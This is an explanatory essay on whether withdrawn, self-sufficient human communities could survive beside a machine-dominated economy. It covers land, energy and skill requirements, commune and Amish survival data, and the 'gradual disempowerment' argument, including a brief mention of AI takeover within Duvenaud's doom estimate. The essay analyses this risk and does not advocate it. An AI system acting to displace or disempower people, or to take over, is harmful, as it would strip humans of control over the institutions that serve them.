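# Opting out of the economy: could self-sufficient human communities survive beside a machine-dominated one?

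## The scenario and what opting out means

A group opts out of the economy when it stops selling its labour to the surrounding economy and depending on purchases from it. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts modern technology, are a common example. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term refers to opting out of a machine-dominated economy, in which AI systems and robots would do nearly all production and direct most investment, so human labour would add little to output. Most people would then have little to sell. Some might try to live beside this economy from their own land and energy, but it is an open question whether they could, and for how long.

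David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, described such a group in *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), a podcast interview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, dates the recording to August 21, 2025. Duvenaud imagines himself and his family living on about an acre of land, or in a big luxury apartment, as part of a commune of perhaps 10 to 100 people. They have accepted leaving the economy and are very wealthy by today's standards. Then the government, or the rest of the economy, starts to regard them as "criminally decadent". Their acre, with its energy and sunshine, supports a few small brains that benefit only themselves, while the same resources could run simulations of millions of beings whom outsiders find more sympathetic or morally superior.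 These beings would be digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences and interests of their own.

People in an apartment do not grow their food, so somebody supplies them. The acre hardly changes this, since its 4,047 square metres give 100 people about 40 square metres each, enough for housing and a few vegetable beds. Duvenaud's commune has stopped working for the machine economy but apparently still lives on its products, or on a stock of them. This matters a great deal for the group's chances of survival, but not for the accusation of decadence, since the group occupies the land either way.

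### The timeline

In Duvenaud's account, the cost of almost every good and service falls at first. There may follow a long period in which things are "kind of OK", with people having lost influence but nobody under much pressure to take more from them. The frightening phase begins later, once the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, he says he has no strong opinion on which. He calls this scarcity a "Malthusian-ish" limit, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that a growing population presses against a limited supply of food.

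He gives no dates, and the length of the comfortable period depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Ten doublings multiply an economy by about 1,000, which is within the range he has in mind. They would take about 235 years at 3% annual growth, but only ten years if machines could double output every year. Output can also grow without using proportionally more land or power, which would delay the limit further. But Duvenaud thinks people might lose the competition for political power well before any physical resource runs short, in which case the comfortable period could end early.

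Wiblin objected that by then people would surely have secured a permanent share of the Earth, which is tiny compared with the resources of space. Duvenaud asked who they would have made that deal with. He compared the commune to a monkey in a jungle next to a growing city. A unified city government might decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows piecemeal, a neighbour will eventually have a strong reason to want the last bit of it.

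The commune scenario is best read as an illustration of a mechanism. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he means the destruction of almost everything he values. That estimate covers every route to such an outcome, including sudden takeovers by AI systems, so we can infer little from it about communes in particular. He was more tentative about whether people would keep their property. He called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and accepted that humans might go on collecting a small rent forever.

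### Gradual disempowerment

The mechanism comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote. The paper argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them in each, without any sudden takeover and even if every AI system follows its operator's instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that these institutions currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They consider the second influence more important and easier to overlook. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so most production is by people and for people. If machines do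 the work, wages disappear, and so does household spending unless something else replaces the income. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens. Firms and states that keep human workers and officials fall behind those that do not, and whoever gains in one domain can use that gain in others, for instance by lobbying against redistribution.

The main question is whether institutions have stayed tolerable because they needed people. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and can afford to be less responsive to their citizens. Duvenaud gives two contrasting examples. In Saudi Arabia, oil pays for jobs that involve little work and political dissent is dangerous, while in Norway a strong democracy committed itself to sharing the proceeds. Norway suggests that good institutions can survive when the state depends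 less on its citizens' work, at least if those institutions existed before the money arrived. But Norwegians still staff their own army, courts and hospitals, so neither country tests the full claim.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if people start with all of the income, and their income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, they end up with 2% of total income but can buy twice as much. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. If food and housing prices triple, for example, the doubled income buys a third less of them than before.

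Kulveit and colleagues give three mechanisms for the absolute kind, and a withdrawn community is exposed to them unequally:

- AI systems may outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. This threatens even a group that buys nothing, because it still occupies ground that others could use.
- Markets may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people live on, as human customers come to matter less. A group that makes everything it needs escapes this one. A group that orders medicines or pump parts from outside does not.
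- People may become unable to take part in economic decisions, because markets move too fast and grow too complex for them. A community with no investments can ignore the markets, though it cannot ignore what they do to the price of the field next door.

### Degrees of withdrawal

Few groups would withdraw completely, and four kinds of dependence can end separately.

Selling labour is the easiest part of economic life to give up, as pensioners do when they retire. Giving up buying is far harder, because a community that grows its own food still needs steel, glass, antibiotics and replacement solar panels. Strict self-sufficiency means producing what the group needs, including replacements for worn-out tools, without outside supplies.

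Not using AI is a separate choice from leaving the economy. A community could run its own robots on its own power and trade with nobody, or it could reject AI at home and buy machine-made goods every week. Avoiding AI may also be hard when dealing with outsiders. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need AI to engage with some parts of culture at all, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A community might, for example, need AI to contest a planning decision.

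Doing without the state is the fullest form of opting out. A group can run its own school and look after its own old people, but its claim to its land usually rests on a public register, a court and, ultimately, a police force. Without these, it could keep its land only through its own strength or its neighbours' restraint. The further a group withdraws, the less an outside failure can hurt it, but the fewer outsiders lose anything if it disappears. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," and outsiders do not need a fully withdrawn community.

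Living on dividends or a basic income is closer to the opposite of opting out. The recipient does no work for the surrounding economy but buys everything from it, and depends on a company, a government or both to keep paying. Duvenaud observes that someone who can no longer earn has no obvious way back after losing their capital, and that people on a basic income would have to compete politically over who deserves how much. Political secession also differs from opting out. A seceding region claims its own law and government but may still import all its food, while a community that opts out can remain under the surrounding state's law and pay its taxes.

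Other people might be forced out of the economy without choosing to leave. The usual reassurance is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative costs differ. *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, gives an example where they don't differ. A person needs one minute to spell-check a document and two minutes to pick colours for a chart, while an AI system needs one microsecond and two microseconds. The ratios match, so neither side gains from dividing the two tasks. Across all tasks the ratios will hardly ever match exactly, so some profitable trade should exist. But the gain may be too small to live on, or smaller than the cost of dealing with a human. Duvenaud makes the second point about employers, who would find people unreliable and slow to work with.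 *On comparative advantage and AGI*, also on LessWrong, compares people to horses, which are still kept, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

People whom employers no longer want could still trade with one another. A baker and a weaver who have both lost their jobs can swap bread for cloth, and if nobody outside wants anything from either of them, they have no outside money to spend elsewhere, so they keep trading with each other. But if the baker receives a dividend, he can buy a machine-made coat for a few dollars instead of trading several days' baking for the weaver's, and the weaver loses a customer. A group with outside income, or with land it can sell, would therefore need rules or strong loyalty to keep its internal trade alive. A group with no outside income and no way to sell its land would need only enough land and skill. This poorer group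 would have a more stable internal market but much less to fall back on after a bad harvest.

### Four terms

Four economic terms recur in any account of such a community. The figures here are invented.

*Autarky* means having no trade with outsiders. A village that grows its own grain, cuts its own timber and trades with no one outside is in autarky, and the food and shelter it gets that way are its autarky living standard. If it buys a box of steel needles each year, it is no longer in autarky, but it is still self-sufficient if it could make the needles itself.

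*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If a community's solar panels yield 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and outsiders would pay 30 cents for each, using that electricity in the community's workshop has an opportunity cost of $3,000 a year, even though the community pays no one.

*Land rent* is what a user would pay per year for a piece of land, excluding anything built on it. Suppose a tenant would pay $20,000 a year for a cottage with its acre, and $12,000 for the same acre if the cottage burned down. The land rent is $12,000. If a data-centre company then offers $200,000 a year for the bare ground, the land rent rises to $200,000, though the cottage and its garden have not changed. A tenant faces the increase when the lease is next renewed, while an owner is affected only if something such as a tax, a tempting offer or a law turns it into a payment or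 a loss.

*Subsistence* is the least income or output on which people can stay alive and raise children. A family of four that needs 1,000 kilograms of grain a year and harvests 1,300 lives above subsistence. If the only wage it could earn in the outside economy would buy 600 kilograms, the family could survive by farming but not by working for that wage.

### The economy of 2026

Today's economy is far from machine-dominated. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts Bureau figures released on October 22, 2026, which show that 40.7% of American firms with 250 or more employees had recently used AI in some business function, against 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. Across all American businesses, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy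 Kent Applied. Firms that use AI have not necessarily handed production over to it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Goldman Sachs found something similar among small firms that had been through its own training programme, though these are not a representative sample. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 84% of the owners using AI had seen no change in their workforce because of it. Adoption is rising quickly, and executives' three-year forecasts are weak evidence about the decades that Duvenaud has in mind.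 But people still do most of the work, so nobody can yet observe how a withdrawn community fares beside an economy that does not need people.

### What survival requires

Such a community can last only if it meets five conditions at once. It must be able to supply its own needs, including spare parts and medicines. It must keep its members and enough of their children, even though life outside may be far more comfortable. It must avoid losing its land to taxes, forced sales or tempting offers. Its surroundings must stay habitable, including parts it may not control, such as the river that waters its fields. Finally, the much stronger society around it must leave it alone.

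A failure in any one of these five is enough to end the community. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding for a century, the chance of all five holding would be only 59%. In practice they are not independent, because a rise in land rent both tempts members to sell and gives outsiders a stronger reason to want the plot.

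## What a self-sufficient community needs in land, energy and people

A community that supplies itself needs most of its land for food, and how much it needs depends mainly on how much meat people eat. In *Carrying capacity of U.S. agricultural land*, Peters, Picardy and colleagues (2016) calculated how much American farmland one person needs under ten different diets, working back from what people eat, through waste, processing and animal feed, to the crops and pasture required. The current American diet needs the most, at 1.08 hectares (2.67 acres) per person, while three vegetarian diets, one of them vegan, need only 0.13 to 0.14 hectares (about a third of an acre), according to the environmental magazine Ensia (2016). Most of the difference is animal feed, which takes up roughly 80% of the available cropland under the current diet, according to the university news site Tufts Now (2016).

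A community of 100 people would need 108 hectares to feed itself on the current American diet, or about 14 on a vegetarian one. These figures use national average crop yields from government statistics, which are set out in a methods supplement, *Data Sources, Assumptions, Supporting Calculations, and Structure of the U.S. Foodprint Model*. Most of the farms in those statistics buy fertiliser, seed and machinery every year. A community without these supplies might harvest half as much per hectare, which would double the 14 hectares to 28. It could save a little land by avoiding the food waste of supermarkets.

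The quality of the land matters too. Peters and colleagues estimate that grazing animals get 1,995 pounds of forage per acre from cropland used as pasture, but only 458 pounds from other grazing land. Cows can graze on hill land that can't grow wheat, so American farmland could support the most people, 807 million, on a vegetarian diet that includes dairy. A vegan diet would leave the pasture unused and support fewer people than two of the diets with meat. A small community on mixed land would probably do best with a few dairy animals, which would also supply vitamin B12, a nutrient almost absent from plants.

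The table adds heating, power and water. Apart from the two food figures, the entries are rough assumptions for a temperate climate and 20 well-insulated houses of five people each. A real community's figures could easily differ by a factor of two.

| Yearly need | Assumption | Total for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Food, current American diet | 1.08 hectares per person | 108 hectares |
| Food, vegetarian diet | 0.14 hectares per person | 14 hectares |
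| Heating with wood | 8,000 kWh of heat per house, from one hectare of managed woodland | 20 hectares |
| Heating with heat pumps instead | 3 kWh of heat from 1 kWh of electricity | 53,000 kWh |
| Other electricity | 1,000 kWh per person, plus 27,000 kWh for pumps, workshop and electric farm machines | 127,000 kWh |
| Tractor fuel, without electric machines | 100 litres of diesel per hectare on 14 hectares | 1,400 litres |
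| Feed for horses, without tractors | Four horses | 5 hectares |
| Household water | 100 litres per person per day | 3,650 cubic metres |
| Irrigation in a dry climate | 300 millimetres of water on 14 hectares | 42,000 cubic metres |

If the community uses electric machines, gets American yields and eats a vegetarian diet, it needs 14 hectares for food and perhaps two for houses, paths and solar panels, for a total of 16 hectares (40 acres). If it farms with horses, heats with wood and gets half the American yield, it needs 28 hectares for food, 20 for firewood, five for the horses and two for buildings, for a total of 55 hectares (136 acres).

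Solar panels that match the community's annual electricity use would need little land, but getting through winter would take far more. With heat pumps, the community would use about 180,000 kWh a year. One kilowatt of panels produces roughly 1,300 kWh a year in a fairly sunny temperate region, so 140 kilowatts would cover the total, on about a third of an acre including the gaps between rows. But in midwinter those panels might deliver 250 kWh a day when the community uses 700. Relying on sunlight alone all winter would take nearly three times as many panels, on about an acre, and batteries that hold about 1,400 kWh for two dark days. Burning wood in the coldest weeks would reduce the number of panels and batteries needed.

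One good well can supply a community's household water. Irrigation takes more than ten times as much, so a community can avoid its largest demand for water by settling where rain is reliable.

### Why one acre is too small

No ordinary farming can feed 100 people from one acre. An acre feeds about three people on the vegetarian figures and less than one on the current American diet. Duvenaud's lower figure of ten people would need more than three acres. Even growing only the most productive crop wouldn't feed 100. American farmers harvest about 180 bushels of corn per acre, or 4.6 tonnes, which contains enough calories for about 20 people. Those people would soon become malnourished eating only corn, and the acre would have no room for housing.

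An acre in a temperate region receives about 6 million kWh of sunlight a year, roughly 60 times the energy in the food 100 people eat. Crops store well under 1% of that sunlight as edible energy, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. Companies already grow edible bacteria by using electricity to split water and feeding the bacteria the hydrogen. If panels covered half the acre and this process turned a sixth of their output into food, it could supply all the calories for 100 people. Their diet would be mostly protein powder, and it would depend on industrial equipment that the community would have to buy or learn to make.

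### Three levels of technology

With hand tools and animals, a community can replace nearly everything it wears out. The main exception is metal, which it can stockpile. If 100 people each lose a kilogram of iron a year to rust and wear, ten tonnes of scrap will last a century, because a blacksmith can rework old iron over charcoal. The community needs no computer chips, but it needs more labour than one with modern machines. If a hectare of cropland takes 150 days of work a year by hand, 28 hectares take 4,200 days, about a third of what 50 adults can do in 250 working days each. Cutting firewood, spinning, weaving and building would fill much of the remaining time.

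These people would lose more in medicine than in anything else. They could have clean water, midwives and simple surgery, but no modern vaccines, reliable antibiotics or insulin unless outsiders supplied them. If one person in 200 needs insulin to survive, a community of 100 has about a 40% chance of including at least one such person. Refrigerated insulin keeps for only a few years, so nobody can store a lifetime's supply.

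*Solar panels and machines bought once* would make life far more comfortable for about a generation. Panels lose only around half a percent of their output a year, so after 30 years they still produce about 86% of their original output. Batteries often fail after 10 to 15 years, and so do inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind that appliances use. By then the community might have plenty of electricity at noon and none at night. It could buy spare inverters at the start, but batteries age even in storage. Pumps, refrigerators and tractors also need chips, seals and bearings that no village workshop can make. The community would also still depend on outsiders for medicine.

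Such a community lives on a stock of industrial goods, even if it trades with nobody for decades. When the stock runs out, it has to return to hand tools, which few of its members may still know how to use. It may also have too little land, having bought 16 hectares when farming with horses takes 55.

*Robots that can repair and copy themselves* would remove most of this wear problem, but in 2026 no robot can build a copy of itself from raw materials. Chips would be the hardest part to make, because an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion and relies on suppliers in many countries. But chips are light enough to stockpile. Suppose robots could make everything except their chips, and a community keeps 20 robots, each with a working life of ten years and 100 grams of chips. It would need two new sets of chips a year, so a century's supply would weigh 20 kilograms and fit in a suitcase.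 The community would still not be self-sufficient, but with that stockpile it could go 100 years without depending on outsiders for chips.

Metals are bulkier, and a small farm is unlikely to have copper ore under it, let alone the rare earth metals in electric motors. Recycling would greatly reduce the need for new metal. If the robots rebuild each machine every ten years and lose 5% of the metal each time, 60% of the original stock remains after a century, so starting with about 1.7 times the metal needed would be enough for that long.

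Medicine may remain difficult to make for longer than chips or metals. A well-equipped laboratory could make insulin with bacteria, but the community may need any of hundreds of drugs, each with its own process and ingredients, and it can't know in advance which ones. It would also need outside research when a new disease arrived, unless its own machines could develop a vaccine.

### Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky"

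The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that futurists overestimate how independent future machines and settlements will be, imagining that small units could do alone what now takes a worldwide economy. His examples include space colonies that import almost no materials from Earth, refrigerator-sized factories that make any product and copies of themselves, and a small group whose AI improves until the group can take over the world.

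Hanson suspects that people make this mistake because human minds evolved in small tribes that supplied nearly all their own needs. Even if he is right, that wouldn't make the forecasts wrong. His stronger argument is that the gains from letting each place specialise far exceed the cost of shipping parts and materials around the world. Small isolated units become more capable over time, but connected ones do too, and they stay well ahead.

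But Hanson's argument is about what people will choose. He accepts that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, but doubts that people will think it worthwhile. He notes that many people fantasise about dropping out to a tropical island and very few do it. His argument implies that members of a withdrawn community will probably be much poorer than people who trade, and that few people will want to join them, but not that they will starve. People who can no longer sell their labour also give up less by leaving than the workers Hanson had in mind.

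Capable robots would weaken one reason to specialise, which is that skills take people years to learn. A dentist can't also be a toolmaker, a vet and an electrician, but a robot might load any of these skills in seconds, so a small community could have the know-how of a large city.

The community's small scale is a harder problem. A machine that makes a million bearings a year would stand idle almost all the time in a community that needs 50, so the community couldn't spread its cost over as many bearings as outsiders do. This would matter less if robots could build the machine cheaply, but it would still take up metal and space, and the community would need many other machines like it. General-purpose tools such as lathes and 3D printers would replace some of these machines, but they make each part more slowly. Skill also can't make up for a lack of copper on the community's land. Robots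 could therefore narrow the gap between an isolated community and the outside economy in some respects, but outsiders would have robots as well as trade.

In 2001 Hanson saw little prospect of software with human breadth of knowledge any time soon, except perhaps by copying human brains. Large language models have since acquired much of that breadth. Yet their developers depend on chips, power equipment and data from all over the world, which fits his broader point about interdependence. A finished model is much easier to keep than to create. If its developer publishes it, a community can store it on a few computers and use it for as long as they last, without contacting the developer again.

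### How small groups can lose skills

Without such a store of knowledge, the community has to preserve its skills by teaching them. Henrich (2004) proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that an isolated population can lose complex skills simply because it has too few people to learn them.

In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, because copying is difficult, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The best of them becomes the person whom everyone copies next. A larger group has a better chance of producing someone who surpasses the old master. If N is the number of learners, the average skill in the group changes in each generation by

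Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves when the second term exceeds α, which happens when N > e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill that is hard to copy has a high α, so it needs more learners.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which had an estimated 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. He left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave 1,000 learners, or 800 (a fifth of the population) without the old. By the same proportion, a community of 100 people has 20 learners. For a skill with α = 6 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration, average skill rises by about 1.3 units per generation with 800 learners and falls by about 2.4 with 20. It holds steady with 227 learners, or a population of roughly 1,100.

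Because N enters as a logarithm, the community would gain little by growing from 100 people to 200. Contact with outsiders could help far more, since N includes everyone from whom a learner can learn. A community that sends apprentices to work with outside masters could have thousands of people to learn from, even if it bought and sold nothing. Losing access to outsiders' knowledge is therefore a greater danger to a community's skills than losing access to their goods.

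Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans came, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, though some archaeologists think seals, rather than people, had eaten the fish. Meanwhile, stone tools slowly improved, which fits the model's prediction that simple skills can survive while harder ones decline.

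Henrich considered whether Tasmania's cold coast made the lost tools less useful. He compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place at the southern tip of South America, where people lived on similar animals but used nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is evidence against the climate explanation, but it can't separate the effect of numbers from other differences between the two peoples.

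Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or the most common practice. They say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Weaving baskets and building seaworthy canoes were harder, and Tasmanians were still doing both thousands of years later. If so, the Tasmanians didn't lose their hardest skills. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group can make up for losing gifted members by practising more.

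In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that children usually start by copying their parents and later copy more successful people. Henrich's original paper included a version in which learners copy the best person only some of the time. Under that rule, skills change more slowly, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same. This part of the reply is convincing as long as some learners do look beyond their parents. But the reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, so it doesn't answer the objection about bone points.

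Comparisons of living or recent societies also give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies counted the members of each group but not the neighbours they exchanged ideas with. Both studies that found a link covered people who farmed, or who farmed and fished. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) also found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. A withdrawn community would be closer to these groups than to hunter-gatherers. However, larger farming populations can support full-time specialists such as blacksmiths, which may explain the pattern better than Henrich's model.

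*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of group size. They had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After watching demonstrations of a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, the students built one or the other in each round and could learn from what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of the original know-how, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use. Nature reported a similar result from a second experiment that year, by Muthukrishna and colleagues.

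Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the Derex data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse, so even this controlled test leaves the matter in dispute. Short games among students are also weak evidence about a village whose members spend years learning a trade from people they know.

A more immediate danger for a community of 100, which doesn't depend on Henrich's model, is losing skills by chance. *Model 9*, an online tutorial on cultural change, notes that this is more likely in small populations. Suppose a community needs 30 essential skills, each known to one person, and each person has a 2% chance per year of dying or leaving before training a successor. It would lose a skill about every 20 months. If two people knew each skill, and the remaining one could train a replacement within a year, a skill would be lost only if both died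 or left in the same year. That would happen about once in 80 years. A community of 100 has enough adults to arrange this if nearly all of them master a trade, but a community of ten does not.

In Tasmania, all knowledge had to pass from person to person. A modern community would also have books, videos and AI tutors, which would reduce the copying errors in Henrich's model and let a beginner revive a skill after its last expert had died. Some skills, such as surgery or forging a good blade, would still take years of practice and correction. A community that keeps its manuals only on computers has to keep the computers running, so it would be wise to print the most important manuals.

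### The Amish as an economy

The Old Order Amish show how a community with limited technology supplies itself. Their population has passed 400,000, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025), because they have many children and most of the children stay. The count covers only horse-and-buggy groups, not related churches whose members drive cars, according to Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026).

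Some Amish settlements are no larger than Duvenaud's commune. The Young Center's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* (2026) lists one of about 10 people at Carmel, Colorado, founded in 2023, and one of about 20 at Clanton, Alabama, founded in 2025. Alabama, Arkansas and Colorado have five settlements of 20 people or fewer, all founded in 2018 or later. These may grow or fail, and they are too new to show that 20 people can live alone for generations. The settlement at Dover, Delaware, founded in 1915, has 2,155 people in 15 church districts, or about 144 per district. The average district is only a little larger than Duvenaud's upper figure, but its members can find a spouse, a harness maker or a teacher in a neighboring district.

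The Amish are also much less self-sufficient than their way of life suggests. In the largest settlements, roughly a third of the men or fewer still farm. Many others build houses and sheds, make furniture or run small shops and factories, often for non-Amish customers. Amish farmers also sell milk, vegetables and livestock to outsiders. The Amish use this income to buy land, steel, glass, cloth, diesel, propane and, in some communities, solar panels and batteries. The law exempts them from parts of the American social security system, but they still pay for hospital treatment, often with help from their church.

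The Amish would lose income if a machine-dominated economy stopped buying from them. A furniture maker whose customers switched to cheaper machine-made tables, for example, could no longer rely on those sales to pay hospital bills and buy farms for his children. Some customers might keep paying extra for handmade goods, but nobody knows how many. Even so, the Amish would start from a stronger position than most people, since they already have farmland, horses, workshops and the skills to use them. Their hundreds of settlements could also trade with each other if outsiders stopped buying, which a single commune of 100 people could not do.

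## Whether members and their children would stay

A community can end without anyone harming it if enough of its members move out. Suppose a community of 100 has 50 adults and depends on 30 essential skills, each known by two of the adults. If 20 adults leave at random, the community loses both experts in about five of those skills, perhaps including its midwife and her only apprentice. The people who left may be comfortable elsewhere, but those who stayed may have to follow them.

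The opportunity cost of staying is the life a member could have outside. Suppose a member's food, housing and clothing would cost $15,000 a year outside, and she values living among her friends and by her own beliefs at another $25,000. She stays as long as she would earn less than $40,000 outside. If she could earn $35,000 there now and outside pay grows by 2% a year, it will pass her limit in about seven years, even if nothing in the community gets worse. A member with the same tastes who could earn $80,000 has reason to leave at once.

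### Who leaves first

The kibbutzim, Israeli communities that traditionally shared their income equally, provide good evidence on whether members stay. When Abramitzky wrote *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* in 2011, they had lasted for a century and had about 120,000 members. He gives three reasons why an economist would expect them to fail: able members can earn more elsewhere, less able people want to join and live off the others, and nobody gains much by working hard.

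A financial crisis in the late 1980s hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, so *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) could compare them. It found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer people and tended to stay closer to equal sharing. Abramitzky's *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* followed individuals and found that those who left were better educated than those who stayed. People who joined had been earning less than people who didn't, so arrivals and departures both lowered the average level of skill.

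Wealth helped kibbutzim keep members because the members owned it jointly. Anyone who left gave up their house and their share of everything else, as Abramitzky explained to Stanford Magazine. A withdrawn community that owns its land jointly would give its members the same reason to stay, as long as the land and buildings were worth staying for. Abramitzky also said that people born in a kibbutz believed in its ideals less strongly than the founders, who had chosen to come. A new commune would probably face this problem after about 20 years, when its first children grew up.

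The data on who left cover only 1983 to 1995. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which assesses Abramitzky's later book, urges caution about applying the data to longer periods. The leavers also entered an economy where their work was in demand.

### When outside work pays nothing

A withdrawn community could do better than the kibbutzim at keeping its most capable people, because they might have no higher wage to leave for. In a machine-dominated economy, an engineer and a cleaner might both earn close to nothing. A good blacksmith might even have more reason to stay than other members, since the community would need his skills and nobody outside would.

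A community could still lose members for other reasons. If outsiders receive a basic income of $60,000 a year, the member in the earlier example leaves, and so does everyone with similar tastes, whatever their skills. Higher wages draw away skilled members first, but a basic income pays everyone the same and could empty a community faster. People with a chronic illness or a sick child would have the most urgent reason to go. Young adults might leave for entertainment and company their own age.

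Whether members stay would depend a lot on who qualifies for the government's basic income. If only people living outside the community qualify, every member has a constant reason to leave. If members qualify too, they can receive the income without leaving and could pool part of it to buy medicines, though they would then depend on the government again.

The outside economy might also offer nothing to members who left. Those who had sold their shares to buy land would receive no dividends. They would then stay because they had nowhere better to go, and poor outsiders might want to join them. The community would have to turn most of these outsiders away or divide its land among more and more people. Kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods to judge what they would contribute, but it would be much harder to do this fairly with people who had nothing to eat.

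### Rules and beliefs

Communities can also try to keep out uncommitted people by setting demanding rules. A ban on meat, or a duty to pray for several hours a day, is a small burden to a believer but a nuisance to someone who only wants free meals. By accepting such rules, members show one another that they mean to stay and work. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century, using historical records of the restrictions and rituals each required. They found that religious communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but found no such link among secular ones.

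Religious communes also lasted longer in general. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, in which 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years but only 17% of the secular ones did. One explanation is that a religious commune promises its main reward after death, so its members can't check whether the promise is true. A secular commune has to make life better now, and its members can compare it with life outside. Duvenaud's commune offers its members luxury, the benefit that a rich machine economy could most easily offer more of.

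Bader and colleagues found a different pattern in modern communes. They took those listed in a 1995 directory and established what had happened to 454 of them by 2000. The average commune had about 18 members, and 19% had disbanded within the five years. At that rate, half of any group of communes would be gone in about 17 years. Religious communes again survived more often, by 86% to 78%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the authors allowed for other factors. Three of these factors did matter:

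- *Owning the land.* Communes that owned all their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Ownership may partly reflect wealth, as in the kibbutzim.
- *Size.* Doubling the membership raised the odds by about 39%, according to the published coefficient. The paper's own text gives 60% for every 1% increase in members, which misreads a logarithm.
- *Age.* Each year that a commune had already existed raised the odds by about 8%, probably in part because the weakest communes fail early.

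Several disbanded communes gave reasons for closing, and none mentioned hostile neighbours. One in California closed after four years because someone sold the land. Another, on 50 acres in Colorado, lasted 11 years and blamed its end on poor leadership, too many people passing through, and having no procedure for settling conflicts. A third dissolved when family demands took up the time of its key members.

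These samples have serious gaps. Bader and colleagues left out 96 communes they couldn't trace, and if all of those had disbanded, the five-year loss would be 33%. Listing in the directory was voluntary, and it included groups of friends sharing a city loft but not monasteries or the colonies of the Hutterites, a farming church that owns its property in common. Neither study can show that strict rules or land ownership caused communes to last. Devoted people may be more likely to accept harsh rules and to stay together, in which case a half-hearted group that copied the rules would lose members sooner.

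### Why the Amish keep growing

The Amish have strict rules, strong beliefs and very high retention. At least 85% of their children join the church as adults, and families have five or more children on average, according to the Young Center. The population doubles about every 20 years. In the year to June 2026, the Amish founded 43 settlements and none dissolved. The number of church districts grew from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*.

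Almost none of this growth comes from converts. Anderson and Thiehoff searched church directories covering about 90% of the Amish and found only 154 people who had joined from outside in nearly a century, according to Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*. Many of them later left. If a withdrawn community attracts as few newcomers, its future depends on its birth rate and how many of its children stay. To avoid shrinking, it needs about 2.4 children per couple if 85% of them stay, or four if half do.

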